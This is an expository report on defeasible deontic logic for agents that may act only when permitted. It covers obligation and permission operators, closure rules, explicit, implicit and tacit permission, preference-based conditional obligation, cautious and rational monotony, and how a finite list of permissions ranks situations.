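# Defeasible deontic logic for agents that act only when permitted: explicit and implicit permissions, prohibitions and obligations

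## Formal norms for agents that need permission to act

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it to study moral and legal reasoning, and computer scientists now also use it to specify how artificial agents should behave. One kind of specification lists what the agent may do, and the agent must find some basis in that list before it acts.

A list of permissions can leave some situations unaddressed. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot at an intersection whose designer lets it cross on green, and on green or flashing orange when no vehicle is coming from the right. Neither entry mentions a red light. One could reason that the robot may cross on red because nobody has forbidden it, or that it must wait because nobody has permitted it. The two entries together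 might also imply an answer that the designer never wrote out. Ciabattoni and colleagues want a formal method for answering such questions from the list and the facts of the situation. Their agent may act only where it has a permission, which the designer either wrote down or left to be derived by logic.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logicians write O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that". Each symbol goes in front of a sentence about an action, so if *c* stands for "the robot crosses", P*c* means that the robot may cross. The modern subject grew out of work that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The system that became standard takes obligation as basic and defines the other two notions from it, as Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, recounts:

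- P*a* = ¬O¬*a*. An act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it.
- F*a* = O¬*a*. An act is forbidden when there is an obligation to refrain from it.

It follows that O*a* = ¬P¬*a*, so one could equally start from permission and define obligation in terms of it, as von Wright did in 1951.

Fourteenth-century scholars already knew that obligation behaves much like necessity, and permission much like possibility. The analogy fails in one respect. Whatever is necessary is true, but people and machines often fail to do what they ought to, so a logic of norms has to allow for unmet obligations.

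The formal P is also weaker than the everyday "may". It would be strange to tell a convicted criminal that he is allowed to spend the next ten years in prison, because "allowed" suggests that he could decline. This example comes from Sven Ove Hansson's "The Varieties of Permission", in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013). The formal operator does not imply that one could decline, and whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* has a separate status, "optional", for acts that one is free to do or not do.

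So far the operators apply to actions without conditions, but few useful norms are unconditional. P*c* permits the robot to cross regardless of what the light shows. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, von Wright calls a norm hypothetical when it applies only under some condition beyond the opportunity to act. An order to shut the window already presupposes that the window is open. An order to shut it *if it starts raining* adds a condition that can't be inferred from the act alone, so it must be stated in the norm. Logicians therefore use two-place operators. P(φ/ψ) means that φ is permitted given ψ, and O(φ/ψ) means that φ is obligatory given ψ.

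An ordinary "if … then" would be a poor substitute for the operator's second place because it would not allow exceptions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of a rule that people must not use private cars on weekends with heavy air pollution. In classical logic, an "if … then" statement stays true whatever is added to its "if" part, so the rule would still ban private cars on a polluted weekend when there is an emergency. With a two-place operator, the prohibition can hold given "weekend and pollution" and fail given "weekend, pollution and emergency".

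### What silence means

None of this settles what the robot should do at the red light, because the operators do not determine how to treat an act that the designer has not addressed. That requires a default, and Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) name the two options in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. Under *prohibitive closure*, an act is forbidden unless one can prove that it is permitted, and under *permissive closure*, it is permitted unless one can prove that it is forbidden.

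In the running example, a user called Karli tells a software assistant that it may let her husband know what prescriptions she is taking. With prohibitive closure, that is the only medical information the assistant may pass on. With permissive closure, Karli's permission changes nothing, since the assistant was already free to tell anyone anything.

Olson and colleagues consider prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain user information, and permissive closure more reasonable for acts like walking or sitting. They do not argue the point at length, but one reason is that wrongly sharing information is harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. If the assistant wrongly keeps quiet, Karli can end the delay with one more sentence, but nobody can recall a medical record sent to the wrong person.

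Von Wright points out that nobody can list all conceivable acts, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. The closure rule's default therefore applies to every act the designer failed to foresee. Prohibitive closure makes such oversights safe but inconvenient, because the agent will not perform even harmless acts unless the designer has listed them.

Forbidding whatever is not permitted can also produce a contradiction. If the robot's list mentions neither crossing on red nor waiting on red, then both crossing and not crossing are forbidden, and the robot breaks a norm whatever it does. Von Wright concludes that the unrestricted rule is absurd unless the list permits, for every possible act, either doing it or refraining from it. He avoids the contradiction by applying the rule only to doing an act. If doing it is not permitted, it is forbidden, and refraining from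 it is automatically permitted. The fallback is then to hold still, which suits a robot at the kerb better than one that has stopped halfway across, so a designer has to think about what counts as "doing" and what as "refraining". Permissive closure does not produce this contradiction, because an agent can have permission both to do something and to refrain from it.

Von Wright treats "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" as a further permissive norm, very broad in content, which a given body of norms may or may not include. He therefore rejects the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's argument that a legal order cannot have gaps because whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted anyway. The prohibitive closure rule, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", is also a further norm, so the designer has to adopt it in addition to the list of permissions.

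### Weak, strong, explicit, implicit and tacit permission

It matters whether a permission was given or comes only from the absence of a prohibition. Von Wright calls an act permitted in the *weak* sense when it is not forbidden. It is permitted in the *strong* sense when it is also subject to a norm, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. The authority may not be aware of having permitted it, because a strong permission can also follow logically from other norms the authority has issued. On von Wright's account, weak permissions are not norms. He had earlier held that permission is only the absence of a prohibition, but he gave up that view in 1963.

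The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross did not follow him, and wrote in 1968 that he had never heard of a law passed to declare a new form of behaviour permitted, such as listening to the wireless. A legislator who sees no reason to interfere keeps silent. If Ross is right, permissions only indicate the limits of prohibitions. Hansson grants that legislators usually proceed this way, but thinks one might well enact a permission in an unregulated area to establish a principle, such as freedom of expression in new media. Governatori and colleagues point to permissions that make an exception to a standing prohibition, like the one that lets authorised personnel past a "No admittance" sign.

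The dispute is different for an agent under prohibitive closure. Ross's legislator can say nothing about an act because citizens are then free to do it. Under prohibitive closure, an act that no rule mentions is forbidden, so the agent may do only what someone has permitted.

The literature also uses "strong permission" in a sense different from von Wright's. For Shi, an agent has a strong permission regarding an outcome when *every* action that secures the outcome (or, in a looser version, leaves it possible) is permitted, and a weak permission when *at least one* such action is. Shi's distinction concerns how much a permission covers. From here on, this report uses the term in von Wright's sense, which concerns where the permission comes from.

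Strong permission still lumps together what the authority stated and what merely follows from it. Hansson therefore works with a threefold division, which he credits to a 1981 paper by Knapp:

- *Explicit*: the owner of a property has told me that I may use the road across it, so I may use the road.
- *Implicit* (Hansson's word is "implied"): a judge has summoned me to testify this afternoon, so I may enter the courthouse.
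- *Tacit*: there is no prohibition against diving in the harbour, so I may dive there.

The permission to enter the courthouse comes from an existing norm, and I can still infer it from the summons after learning about other norms. I am permitted to dive only because no norm forbids it, so a single by-law I had overlooked would end that permission.

Ciabattoni and colleagues adopt the three kinds of permission and rank them for an agent that needs permission to act. Crossing on green is explicitly permitted. Crossing when the light is not red and nothing is coming from the right is implicitly permitted, although no entry on the list has exactly that wording. Crossing on red is at most tacitly permitted, and the robot should not act on a tacit permission, because the absence of a prohibition does not show that anything on the list supports the act.

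An agent that needs permission to act relies heavily on implicit permissions, and it is far from obvious which permissions a list implies. Governatori and colleagues ask whether *b* is strongly permitted when *a* is strongly permitted and *b* follows logically from *a*. For example, crossing slowly entails crossing. A robot with permission to cross slowly plainly has permission to cross in some way, but its designer would not want it to infer permission to cross at any speed. Anyone defining a logic of implicit permission has to specify whether permission to cross means permission to cross in some way or in any way.

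The standard definition, P*a* = ¬O¬*a*, does not distinguish these kinds of permission, because it means only that there is no obligation not to do *a*. There is no obligation to stay off the road because the owner gave permission, none to stay out of the courthouse because of the summons, and none to refrain from diving because nobody ever imposed one. All three permissions are written P*a*, whatever their origin.

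Adding a label to P would not be enough, because almost every deontic logic lets one swap logically equivalent sentences. "The robot crosses" is equivalent to "the robot crosses or the robot crosses", so if P holds of the first, it also holds of the second, even though the designer wrote only the first. Whether a sentence is on a list depends on its wording, so an operator that treats equivalent sentences alike cannot represent which sentences are listed. Everyday language also blurs this distinction. A designer can say "The robot may cross on green" to grant a permission, and an engineer can say it to report that the robot has one.

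Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore add a separate operator, △. The formula △α is true exactly when α, in that exact wording, is on the list, which they call the permission base. If α is on the list, △α holds, but △(α ∨ α) does not unless the designer also listed α ∨ α. Requiring the exact wording keeps the list finite, because a list closed under logical equivalence would have infinitely many entries. The designer can also delete an entry directly, whereas removing an inferred permission requires removing the entries that support it.

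### Two senses of "defeasible"

A conclusion is *defeasible* if it can no longer follow once a premise is added. Conclusions in classical logic are not defeasible, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Many conclusions about norms are defeasible, for either of two reasons.

In legal reasoning and much of deontic logic, a defeasible norm is one that has exceptions. For example, drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. A driver who sees the lights concludes that she must not turn, then drops that conclusion when she sees the sign. The rule and its exception were both in force all along, and only her knowledge of the facts changed. A logic for such cases needs a way to decide which norm prevails when two conflict.

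Ciabattoni and colleagues use "defeasible" for conclusions drawn from a list of norms that may be incomplete. Suppose a designer lists only one permission, that the robot may wait. Waiting is permitted and nothing supports leaving, so one concludes that the robot ought to wait. If the designer then adds that the robot may leave, and leaving is possible, both acts are permitted and the robot is no longer obliged to wait. The conclusion changed because the list grew, not because a norm had an exception or two norms conflicted.

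Karli's assistant has to handle both. As long as she has mentioned only her husband, prohibitive closure forbids it to tell her children anything. When she says that it must share her health conditions with them, that default prohibition lapses because the list has grown. If she later says "Do not share my medical records", this contradicts the earlier instruction. Olson and colleagues give priority to the later and broader prohibition, so the added statement takes away the assistant's permission to tell the children.

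In the logic of Ciabattoni and colleagues, adding premises never removes an implicit permission, because implicit permissions follow from the premises by a monotonic consequence relation, as in classical logic. New premises can withdraw only prohibitions and obligations, so a designer who wants to take back a permission has to delete a premise.

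## Conditional obligation by ranking situations, and cautious monotony

The two-place operators P(φ/ψ) and O(φ/ψ) still need a definition that lets a norm hold under one condition and fail under a stronger one. The best-known approach ranks situations from better to worse and uses what the best ones have in common.

Standard deontic logic has no ranking. It only separates situations in which all is as it should be from situations in which something has gone wrong. This is too coarse for contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone has violated another norm. A driver who takes his car out despite a driving ban should still keep to the speed limit, but a two-way division puts careful and reckless ban-breakers in the same class. With a ranking, one can treat the careful driver's situation as second best. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment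 of HOL*, trace the idea to work by Hansson (1969) and Lewis (1973). (This is Bengt Hansson, not the Sven Ove Hansson who wrote about the varieties of permission.)

### The best situations

A model consists of a set of possible situations and a relation ⪰ between them, where s ⪰ t means that s is at least as good as t. If s ⪰ t holds and t ⪰ s does not, s is strictly better than t, written s ≻ t. If both hold, the two are equally good. If neither holds, they are incomparable, as two routes might be when one is safer and the other is faster.

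To find out whether φ is obligatory or permitted given ψ:

1. Collect all the situations in which ψ holds.
2. Cross out every situation that is strictly worse than some other situation in the collection. The ones left over are the best ψ-situations.
3. O(φ/ψ) is true if φ holds in all of the best ψ-situations, and P(φ/ψ) is true if φ holds in at least one of them.

It follows that φ is permitted given ψ exactly when ¬φ is not obligatory given ψ. Permission to cross therefore means that some way of crossing is permitted, but not necessarily every way. If the robot crosses slowly in one of the best green-light situations, P(cross/green) is true, even if every situation in which it races across ranks near the bottom.

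If ψ holds in no situation, there are no best ψ-situations, so for every φ, O(φ/ψ) is trivially true and P(φ/ψ) is false.

Step 2 counts a ψ-situation as best if no other ψ-situation ranks above it. Some authors apply a stricter test, on which a situation is best only if it is at least as good as *every* other ψ-situation. The two tests can give different answers when the ranking leaves some situations incomparable. For example, if the robot can turn left or right and the ranking does not compare the two, both turns are best and therefore permitted on the first test, but neither is on the stricter test, so an agent that needs permission to act can make neither turn. Ciabattoni and colleagues use the first test, and so does everything below.

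### Why an obligation can lapse under a stronger condition

This example again uses the ban on private cars on polluted weekends, with its exception for emergencies. In the following made-up model, every situation falls on a polluted weekend, and each is strictly better than the ones below it.

| Situation | Emergency | Someone drives |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | no | no |
| s2 | yes | yes |
| s3 | no | yes |
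| s4 | yes | no |

Let ⊤ stand for a condition that always holds, so that O(φ/⊤) is an unconditional obligation. The best situation overall is s1, in which nobody drives, so O(¬drive/⊤) is true. In an emergency, only s2 and s4 remain possible, and s2 is better, so O(drive/emergency) is true. The ban on driving no longer applies because the stronger condition excludes s1, the situation that supported it.

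*Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2022) describes two inferences that should fail for any defeasible conditional obligation. One is strengthening the condition, which failed above. The other is *factual detachment*, which derives an unconditional obligation O(φ/⊤) from O(φ/ψ) and ψ.

Factual detachment fails in the same model. Suppose the actual situation is s4, where there is an emergency and the car is still in the garage. Both O(drive/emergency) and "emergency" are true, but O(drive/⊤) is false because the best situation overall is s1. If we could detach the obligation, there would be both an unconditional duty to drive and an unconditional duty not to drive.

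The logic has two ways to express the intuition that the person in s4 ought to drive. The conditional obligation O(drive/emergency) already covers the case. We can also treat the emergency as a settled fact and remove s1 and s3 from the context, which makes O(drive/⊤) true. So an obligation detaches when its condition holds in every situation in the context, but not when the condition merely happens to be true. An agent's unconditional obligations can therefore depend on which facts it treats as fixed. A robot waiting at a red light may get different unconditional obligations if it keeps green-light situations in its context than if it has ruled them out.

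O(¬drive/⊤) and O(drive/emergency) are both true in the model, so the ban lapses in an emergency because of an exception, not because a norm was added. Ciabattoni and colleagues call this *local* non-monotonicity, and use *global* for cases in which a new premise removes a conclusion.

Treating exceptions this way has a side effect. There is no emergency in s1, so the model also makes it obligatory that there be no emergency. Likewise, whenever φ is forbidden in general but obligatory given ψ, ¬ψ is obligatory. If ψ held in one of the best situations overall, that situation would also be a best ψ-situation, so φ would have to hold in it, contrary to the general prohibition. Few people would object to a norm against emergencies, but many exceptions are for innocent conditions. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent claim only that this kind of logic gives a "minimal account of exceptions". They agree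 with critics that a better account needs a second ranking, by how normal the situations are.

### Åqvist's systems

The general laws of obligation depend on what one assumes about ⪰. Lennart Åqvist presented three systems, E, F and G, in 1987, and Xavier Parent added F+(CM) in 2014. All four also contain □φ, which means φ holds in every situation, and ♢φ, which means φ holds in at least one. The table lists the systems from weakest to strongest.

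| System | Characteristic axiom | Assumption about the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| E | basic axioms only | none |
| F | D*: ♢ψ → (O(φ/ψ) → P(φ/ψ)) | limited: if ψ holds somewhere, there is a best ψ-situation |
| F+(CM) | CM: (O(φ/ψ) ∧ O(χ/ψ)) → O(χ/ψ ∧ φ) | smooth: every ψ-situation is either among the best or worse than one of the best |
| G | RM: (P(φ/ψ) ∧ O(χ/ψ)) → O(χ/ψ ∧ φ) | limited, transitive (if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ u, then s ⪰ u) and total (no two situations are incomparable) |

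The basic axioms of E hold for any relation. Most are routine. For example, conditions that hold in exactly the same situations trigger the same obligations, and if φ and φ → χ are both obligatory given ψ, so is χ. Another axiom derives O(φ → χ/ψ) from O(χ/ψ ∧ φ), which moves φ from the condition into the content of the obligation.

If ψ stands for a theft, the axiom O(ψ/ψ) means here only that the best situations with a theft all contain a theft. It looks stranger because it seems to mean that, given a theft, there ought to be one. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent acknowledge that logicians have long argued about whether a logic of obligation should have such a law.

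E allows rankings with no best situation. For example, three situations may beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, or there may be an endless series of ever better ones. Then O(φ/ψ) is true for every φ, including contradictory ones, and nothing is permitted. F excludes this by requiring the ranking to be limited. By its axiom D*, if ψ is possible, whatever is obligatory given ψ is also permitted, so no two obligations under a possible condition directly contradict each other.

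G is usually axiomatized with a law that Wolfgang Spohn published in 1975, (P(φ/ψ) ∧ O(φ → χ/ψ)) → O(χ/ψ ∧ φ), instead of RM. Parent and Benzmüller point out that one can derive each from the other in E, and RM is easier to compare with CM. CM differs from RM only in its first part, which has "φ is obligatory" instead of "φ is permitted". By D*, whatever is obligatory given a possible condition is also permitted, so CM follows from RM and D*, and G includes F+(CM).

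Limitedness and smoothness are awkward to check because they depend on which formulas hold in which situations, as well as on the shape of the ranking. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, proved that finite models are enough to characterise all four systems, and that simpler conditions can then replace limitedness and smoothness. It's enough for F that strict betterness has no cycles, and for F+(CM) that ⪰ is transitive.

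### Cautious monotony

CM began as a rule about belief. In 1985 Dov Gabbay asked what minimal conditions an inference relation must satisfy to count as a logic if new information can overturn its conclusions. One of his three conditions was "weak monotonicity", which David Makinson later renamed cautious monotonicity. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor built a family of logics around Gabbay's conditions and gave them models with a preference ordering. They read the conditional as "if ψ, normally φ", so CM means that if you learn something you already expected, you can keep your other expectations.

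In their example, we expect rain tonight and expect a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow's race. We should then still expect Fireball to win if it rains, since we already expected the rain. They also argue that CM is practical because reasoners constantly learn new facts, and with CM they don't have to revise their beliefs whenever an expected fact turns up.

CM fails if "normally" means "with a probability above some threshold", as Kraus and colleagues mention. Suppose the threshold is 80% and that, out of 100 race weekends, it rained on 81, Fireball won on 81, and both happened on 62. Rain and a win each pass the threshold. But Fireball won only 62 of the 81 wet races, about 77%, so given rain we no longer expect a win. This happens because each expectation allowed some exceptions, and all 19 of Fireball's losses fell on wet weekends. O(φ/ψ) allows no exceptions among the best situations,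 so this problem does not arise for obligations.

For obligations, Parent and Benzmüller take CM to mean that complying with one obligation leaves the others in the same context unchanged. Suppose that when a patient calls, a care robot ought to bring the medicine and ought to knock before entering. CM implies that it still ought to knock given that it is bringing the medicine. Without CM, meeting one obligation could release the robot from another, and it would have to work out its obligations again each time it met one.

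The proof uses smoothness. Assume O(φ/ψ) and O(χ/ψ), and let s be any best situation among those where ψ and φ both hold. We need to show that χ holds in s.

1. Suppose s is not among the best ψ-situations. By smoothness, some best ψ-situation t is strictly better than s.
2. Since φ is obligatory given ψ, φ holds in t.
3. So t is a situation with both ψ and φ that is better than s. But s was one of the best of those, which is a contradiction.
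4. Therefore s is among the best ψ-situations after all, and since χ is obligatory given ψ, χ holds in s.

Step 1 is where smoothness does its work. Limitedness would tell us only that some best ψ-situation exists, not that it is better than s. Here is a ranking that is limited but not smooth, using the care robot:

- a: the robot brings the medicine and knocks.
- b: the robot stays where it is.
- c: the robot brings the medicine and does not knock.

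Let a ≻ b and b ≻ c, with a and c unranked relative to each other. When all three are available, a is the only best situation, so bringing the medicine and knocking are both obligatory. Given that the robot brings the medicine, b is no longer available. No remaining situation is better than c, so the robot may walk in without knocking. The ranking isn't smooth, because the only situation better than c is b, which is not one of the best. It seems perverse to hold that a is better than b and b better than c, but not that a is better than c, which is a good reason to expect CM to hold in ordinary cases.

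Smoothness is sufficient but not necessary for CM. Parent and Benzmüller used a counterexample-search program to find a ranking that has a cycle of strict betterness and is not smooth, but still satisfies CM. In *Reactive preferential structures and nonmonotonic consequence*, Gabbay and Schlechta (2018) define a weaker property, "essential smoothness", that also suffices.

An agent that works from permissions can use CM in another form. Put ¬χ in place of χ and take the contrapositive:

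(O(φ/ψ) ∧ P(χ/ψ ∧ φ)) → P(χ/ψ)

In words, if φ is obligatory given ψ, and χ is permitted given ψ and φ, then χ is permitted given ψ. Suppose the robot must stop at the kerb when a car is coming, and may flash its lights when a car is coming and the robot has stopped. Then it may flash its lights when a car is coming. This permission holds because the robot flashes its lights in at least one of the best situations where a car is coming. It stops in all of those situations, so the permission doesn't let it flash its lights instead of stopping.

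The converse also holds, without any assumption about the ranking. If φ is obligatory given ψ and χ is permitted given ψ, then χ is true in some best ψ-situation. φ is also true in that situation, and no situation with both ψ and φ ranks above it, so χ is permitted given ψ and φ. So in a smooth ranking, adding an obligation to the condition does not change what is permitted or obligatory.

### Rational monotony

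RM, or *rational monotony*, is the corresponding principle for permissions. Parent and Benzmüller interpret it to mean that using a permission leaves our other obligations in force. RM is much less reliable than CM and can fail even in a finite, transitive ranking.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take two meal trays upstairs. It can use the lift or a ramp, but the ramp is too narrow for both trays together, so there are three situations:

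- a: the robot uses the lift and carries one tray at a time. This is the safest option and the slowest.
- b: the robot uses the ramp and carries one tray at a time. This is less safe than a, but the fastest.
- c: the robot uses the lift and carries both trays together. This is exactly as safe as b, slower than b and faster than a.

One situation is better than another if it does at least as well on both safety and speed, and better on one. So b ≻ c, while a is incomparable with both. The best situations are a and b. The robot carries one tray at a time in both, so it is obliged to do so. It uses the lift in a, so it is permitted to use the lift.

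If we add to the condition that the robot uses the lift, only a and c are left. Neither is better than the other, so the robot may carry both trays together. Before, c was unacceptable only because b was better, and taking the lift rules out b. The robot therefore loses an obligation by using a permission. This doesn't violate CM, because using the lift was never obligatory.

If the ranking were total and transitive, this could not happen. Since a and b are both best, they would have to be equally good, so a would also rank above c. But a total ranking requires someone to decide how to weigh safety against speed in every possible case.

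Lehmann and Magidor argue in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that any reasonable method of nonmonotonic inference should satisfy RM. They are writing about what to believe, where it's at least plausible that one can order all situations by how normal they are. The argument is weaker for norms, because RM would force a designer to specify how safety trades off against speed, and the designer may have good reasons not to.

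The permission-base logic of Ciabattoni and colleagues agrees with F+(CM) on every formula without △, so for plain obligations CM is valid in it and RM is not. An agent using this logic can keep its other obligations after complying with one, but must recheck them after acting on a permission.

### Objections to transitivity and smoothness

Rozplokhas notes that people who use such models for conditional reasoning usually assume transitivity and smoothness, but that both are controversial when ⪰ represents comparative goodness.

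The best-known objection to transitivity comes from population ethics. Derek Parfit's *mere addition paradox* compares three populations. In A, everyone has a very high quality of life. A⁺ contains an equally large group that is just as well off, plus some extra people whose lives are somewhat worse but still worth living. B is as large as A⁺, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A⁺ and below the level in A. Three judgements all seem plausible:

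- A⁺ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living can't make things worse.
- B is better than A⁺, because it has a higher average and more equality.
- A is better than B.

If betterness is transitive, the first two judgements imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third. Larry Temkin and others responded by giving up transitivity.

Parent and Benzmüller tested whether one has to discard transitivity. They translated "A is at least as good as B" as "A is permitted given A or B" and checked the three judgements in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. If "best" means "unbeaten", as it does here, the judgements contradict each other in every finite transitive ranking. They are consistent if the ranking is only *acyclic*, meaning that strict betterness never runs in a circle, so one can weaken transitivity instead of discarding it.

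Their tests did not include CM, but a check by hand shows that this solution violates it. A counterexample has one situation for each population, with A ≻ B and B ≻ A⁺, and leaves A and A⁺ unranked relative to each other. This ranking has the same structure as the one in which the care robot could skip knocking. With all three populations available, A is obligatory and B is forbidden. If we add to the condition only that B does not come about, as the prohibition requires, then nothing beats A⁺ any more and A is no longer obligatory.

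No other smooth ranking fits these judgements either. By the first judgement, some best situation s among the A- and A⁺-situations is an A⁺-situation. It can't be among the best of all three kinds, because B is better than A⁺. So by smoothness there is a situation t that is better than s and among the best of all three. Since no A- or A⁺-situation is better than s, t must be a B-situation. Then t is also among the best of the A- and B-situations, but by the third judgement no B-situation is.

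Anyone who accepts all three judgements, as translated here, therefore has to reject CM. One can instead treat CM as a reason to reject one of the judgements. A total utilitarian, who ranks populations by the sum of well-being, already rejects the third. I find it hard to say which side has the stronger argument, but the case for CM in everyday duties, like bringing medicine and knocking, doesn't depend on how one ranks populations.

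A milder objection is that equal goodness may not be transitive. If people can't notice small differences, a may be as good as b, and b as good as c, while a is noticeably better than c. Here ⪰ is not transitive, but ≻ can still be, and in a finite model that is enough for smoothness. Starting from any situation that isn't best, we can move to better ones until none is better, and by transitivity the last is better than the first. CM therefore still holds, but RM can fail. Suppose φ holds in b and c, and χ in a and b. The best situations are a and b, so χ is obligatory and φ is permitted. Given φ, the best situations are b and c, and χ fails in c, so χ is not obligatory given φ.

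Lewis objected to smoothness because he rejected the assumption that there must always be a best situation. Suppose that for every sum one could give to charity, a larger sum would be better. Then no situation is best, and on the definition used so far everything is obligatory. To handle such cases, Lewis proposed that O(φ/ψ) is true if ψ is impossible, or if there is a situation with ψ and φ such that φ holds in every ψ-situation at least as good as it. On this rule one ought to give at least 100 euros, at least 1,000 euros, and so on for every sum, but it doesn't follow that one ought to give nothing. However, Parent and Benzmüller report that on Lewis's rule CM requires the ranking to be both transitive and total.

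Those who assume smoothness mostly reply that little depends on it. Kraus and colleagues call it a technical condition that matters only for infinite models, provided that strict preference is transitive and has no cycles. According to *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019), Lehmann and Magidor observed that smoothness can be ignored if the language can express only finitely many distinct propositions. Ciabattoni and colleagues add that a more complicated truth condition makes the same formulas valid without assuming smoothness.

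They don't have to assume that the ranking in their own logic is transitive or smooth. The ranking comes from the designer's list of permissions, and because that list is finite, the ranking always has both properties. A designer who thinks moral betterness lacks these properties can still object that no such list captures it.

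## How a list of explicit permissions ranks situations

The examples so far simply assumed a ranking. Ciabattoni and colleagues compute it from the permission base, by checking which entries on the list are true in each situation. They proceed as follows:

1. A situation has two parts, a permission base B and a valuation V. B is a finite list of formulas. V is the set of atomic sentences, such as "the robot is charging", that are true in the situation.
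2. △α is true in a situation exactly when α is on its list B. Whether α itself is true there makes no difference, since a robot can have permission to charge while it is doing something else.
3. For each situation s, collect the entries on the list that are true in s. Call this set Sat(s).
4. s is at least as good as t (s ⪰ t) when Sat(s) includes everything in Sat(t). It is strictly better when Sat(s) also contains at least one entry that is missing from Sat(t).
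5. The context is the set of situations compatible with the facts taken as fixed, and it must include the actual situation. The best ψ-situations, P(φ/ψ) and O(φ/ψ) have the same definitions as before, applied to the situations in the context.

Entries can contain "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and △, but not P or O. A designer therefore can't list an implicit permission, which must be derived from the ranking.

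Step 1 allows different situations to have different lists, in which case the ranking depends on which list is used. Ciabattoni and colleagues mostly work with models that satisfy *absoluteness*, meaning that all situations in the context share one list. This suits a designer who writes the list before the robot sets off and doesn't rewrite it when the light changes. Åqvist's systems similarly use a single ranking for all situations.

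Under absoluteness, △α is true either everywhere in the context or nowhere, so listing △α itself, as a permission to permit α, can't make one situation better than another. Ciabattoni and colleagues suggest dropping absoluteness to study such second-order permissions. For the same reason, representing what would be permitted if the list were longer requires a second model with the longer list.

### A ranking worked out by hand

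Suppose a robot's list is {p, q}, where p means that it charges its battery and q means that it delivers parcels. There are four possible valuations:

| Situation | Charging (p) | Delivering (q) | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | {p, q} |
| s2 | yes | no | {p} |
| s3 | no | yes | {q} |
| s4 | no | no | empty |

In the diagram, each line runs from a better situation down to a worse one.

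```
            s1 {p, q}
           /         \
      s2 {p}         s3 {q}
           \         /
            s4 { }
```

s2 and s3 are incomparable, because neither {p} nor {q} includes the other.

If all four situations are in the context, s1 is the only best one. Charging and delivering are then both permitted, and even obligatory in the plain sense of O. This is an odd result for two permissions, and it needs separate discussion once defeasible obligations have been introduced.

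If the charger is fixed to a wall, the robot can't charge and deliver at the same time. This removes s1 from the context, and s2 and s3 are both best. Charging is permitted because of s2, and not charging because of s3. Doing neither is still not permitted, because s4 is worse than both. Ciabattoni and colleagues use a model with just s2 and s3 to show that an explicit permission for p does not forbid ¬p.

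Suppose a robot may wait in the lobby, may take the lift, and may ring the bell upstairs. Waiting satisfies one entry, and taking the lift and ringing satisfies two. Under set inclusion the two options are incomparable, because neither set of satisfied entries contains the other, so both are permitted. Counting the entries may seem simpler, but it would make waiting the worse option, and the robot would lose a permission that its designer wrote down.

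Counting would also make the ranking total, and rational monotony would then hold, but only because every entry would have the same weight. Set inclusion requires neither weights nor priorities. *On the Two Faces of Deontics* (van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, 2011), by contrast, pairs a ranking of situations with a "law" that orders properties by priority.

### Lorini's belief bases

The idea of building situations out of lists comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Standard models start with a set of possible worlds and a relation specifying which of them an agent considers possible. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, objected that these models don't explain where that relation comes from. He started with a *belief base*, a list of what the agent explicitly believes, and computed the relation from it. The agent considers a situation possible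 if everything on its list is true there. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible within the context.

In one of Lorini's examples, two agents take it for granted that p implies q, so the context contains only situations where this is true. Both agents have p on their lists but not q. They still implicitly believe q because, in this context, q is true in every situation where p is true.

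Lorini later helped apply the method to other attitudes, including the permissions in the 2025 paper. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024), an agent finds a situation attractive if at least one of the things it desires is true there, whereas a situation is compatible with the agent's beliefs only if all of those beliefs are true there.

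Neither test would work well for permissions. If a situation had to satisfy the whole list, a designer could not permit both p and ¬p, since no situation satisfies both. Permitting both is sensible, because it leaves the choice to the robot. If satisfying one entry were enough, s1, s2 and s3 would be equally good. Comparing the sets avoids both problems. With {p, ¬p} on the list, every situation satisfies exactly one of the two entries, and satisfying one gives no advantage over satisfying the other.

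A list of permissions is also much shorter than an explicit ranking of situations. De Lima and colleagues calculate that a standard model of a card game with four players, each holding five of fifty cards, has 5.5 × 10²³ situations. Nobody could rank that many by hand, but a designer can write a list and use it to compare any two situations when needed.

### Why the wording matters

△p does not imply △(p ∨ p), but p and p ∨ p are true in exactly the same situations. A designer could therefore replace p with p ∨ p, or list both, without changing the ranking of situations.

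Adding a formula that follows from the list can change the ranking, even though the formula seems redundant. "The robot charges if and only if it delivers" follows from p and q together. If the designer adds it to {p, q}, s4 satisfies an entry that s2 and s3 don't, because the robot does neither in s4. This makes s4 incomparable with both, so doing neither becomes permitted when the robot can't charge and deliver at once. It would therefore be a mistake to close the list under logical consequence, even if infinite lists were no problem.

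The ranking also depends on how the designer divides permissions between entries. Suppose the list contains only p ∧ q instead of p and q separately. Then only s1 satisfies the entry, and s2, s3 and s4 tie at the bottom. If s1 is impossible, these three are all best, so in this model the robot is allowed to skip both tasks.

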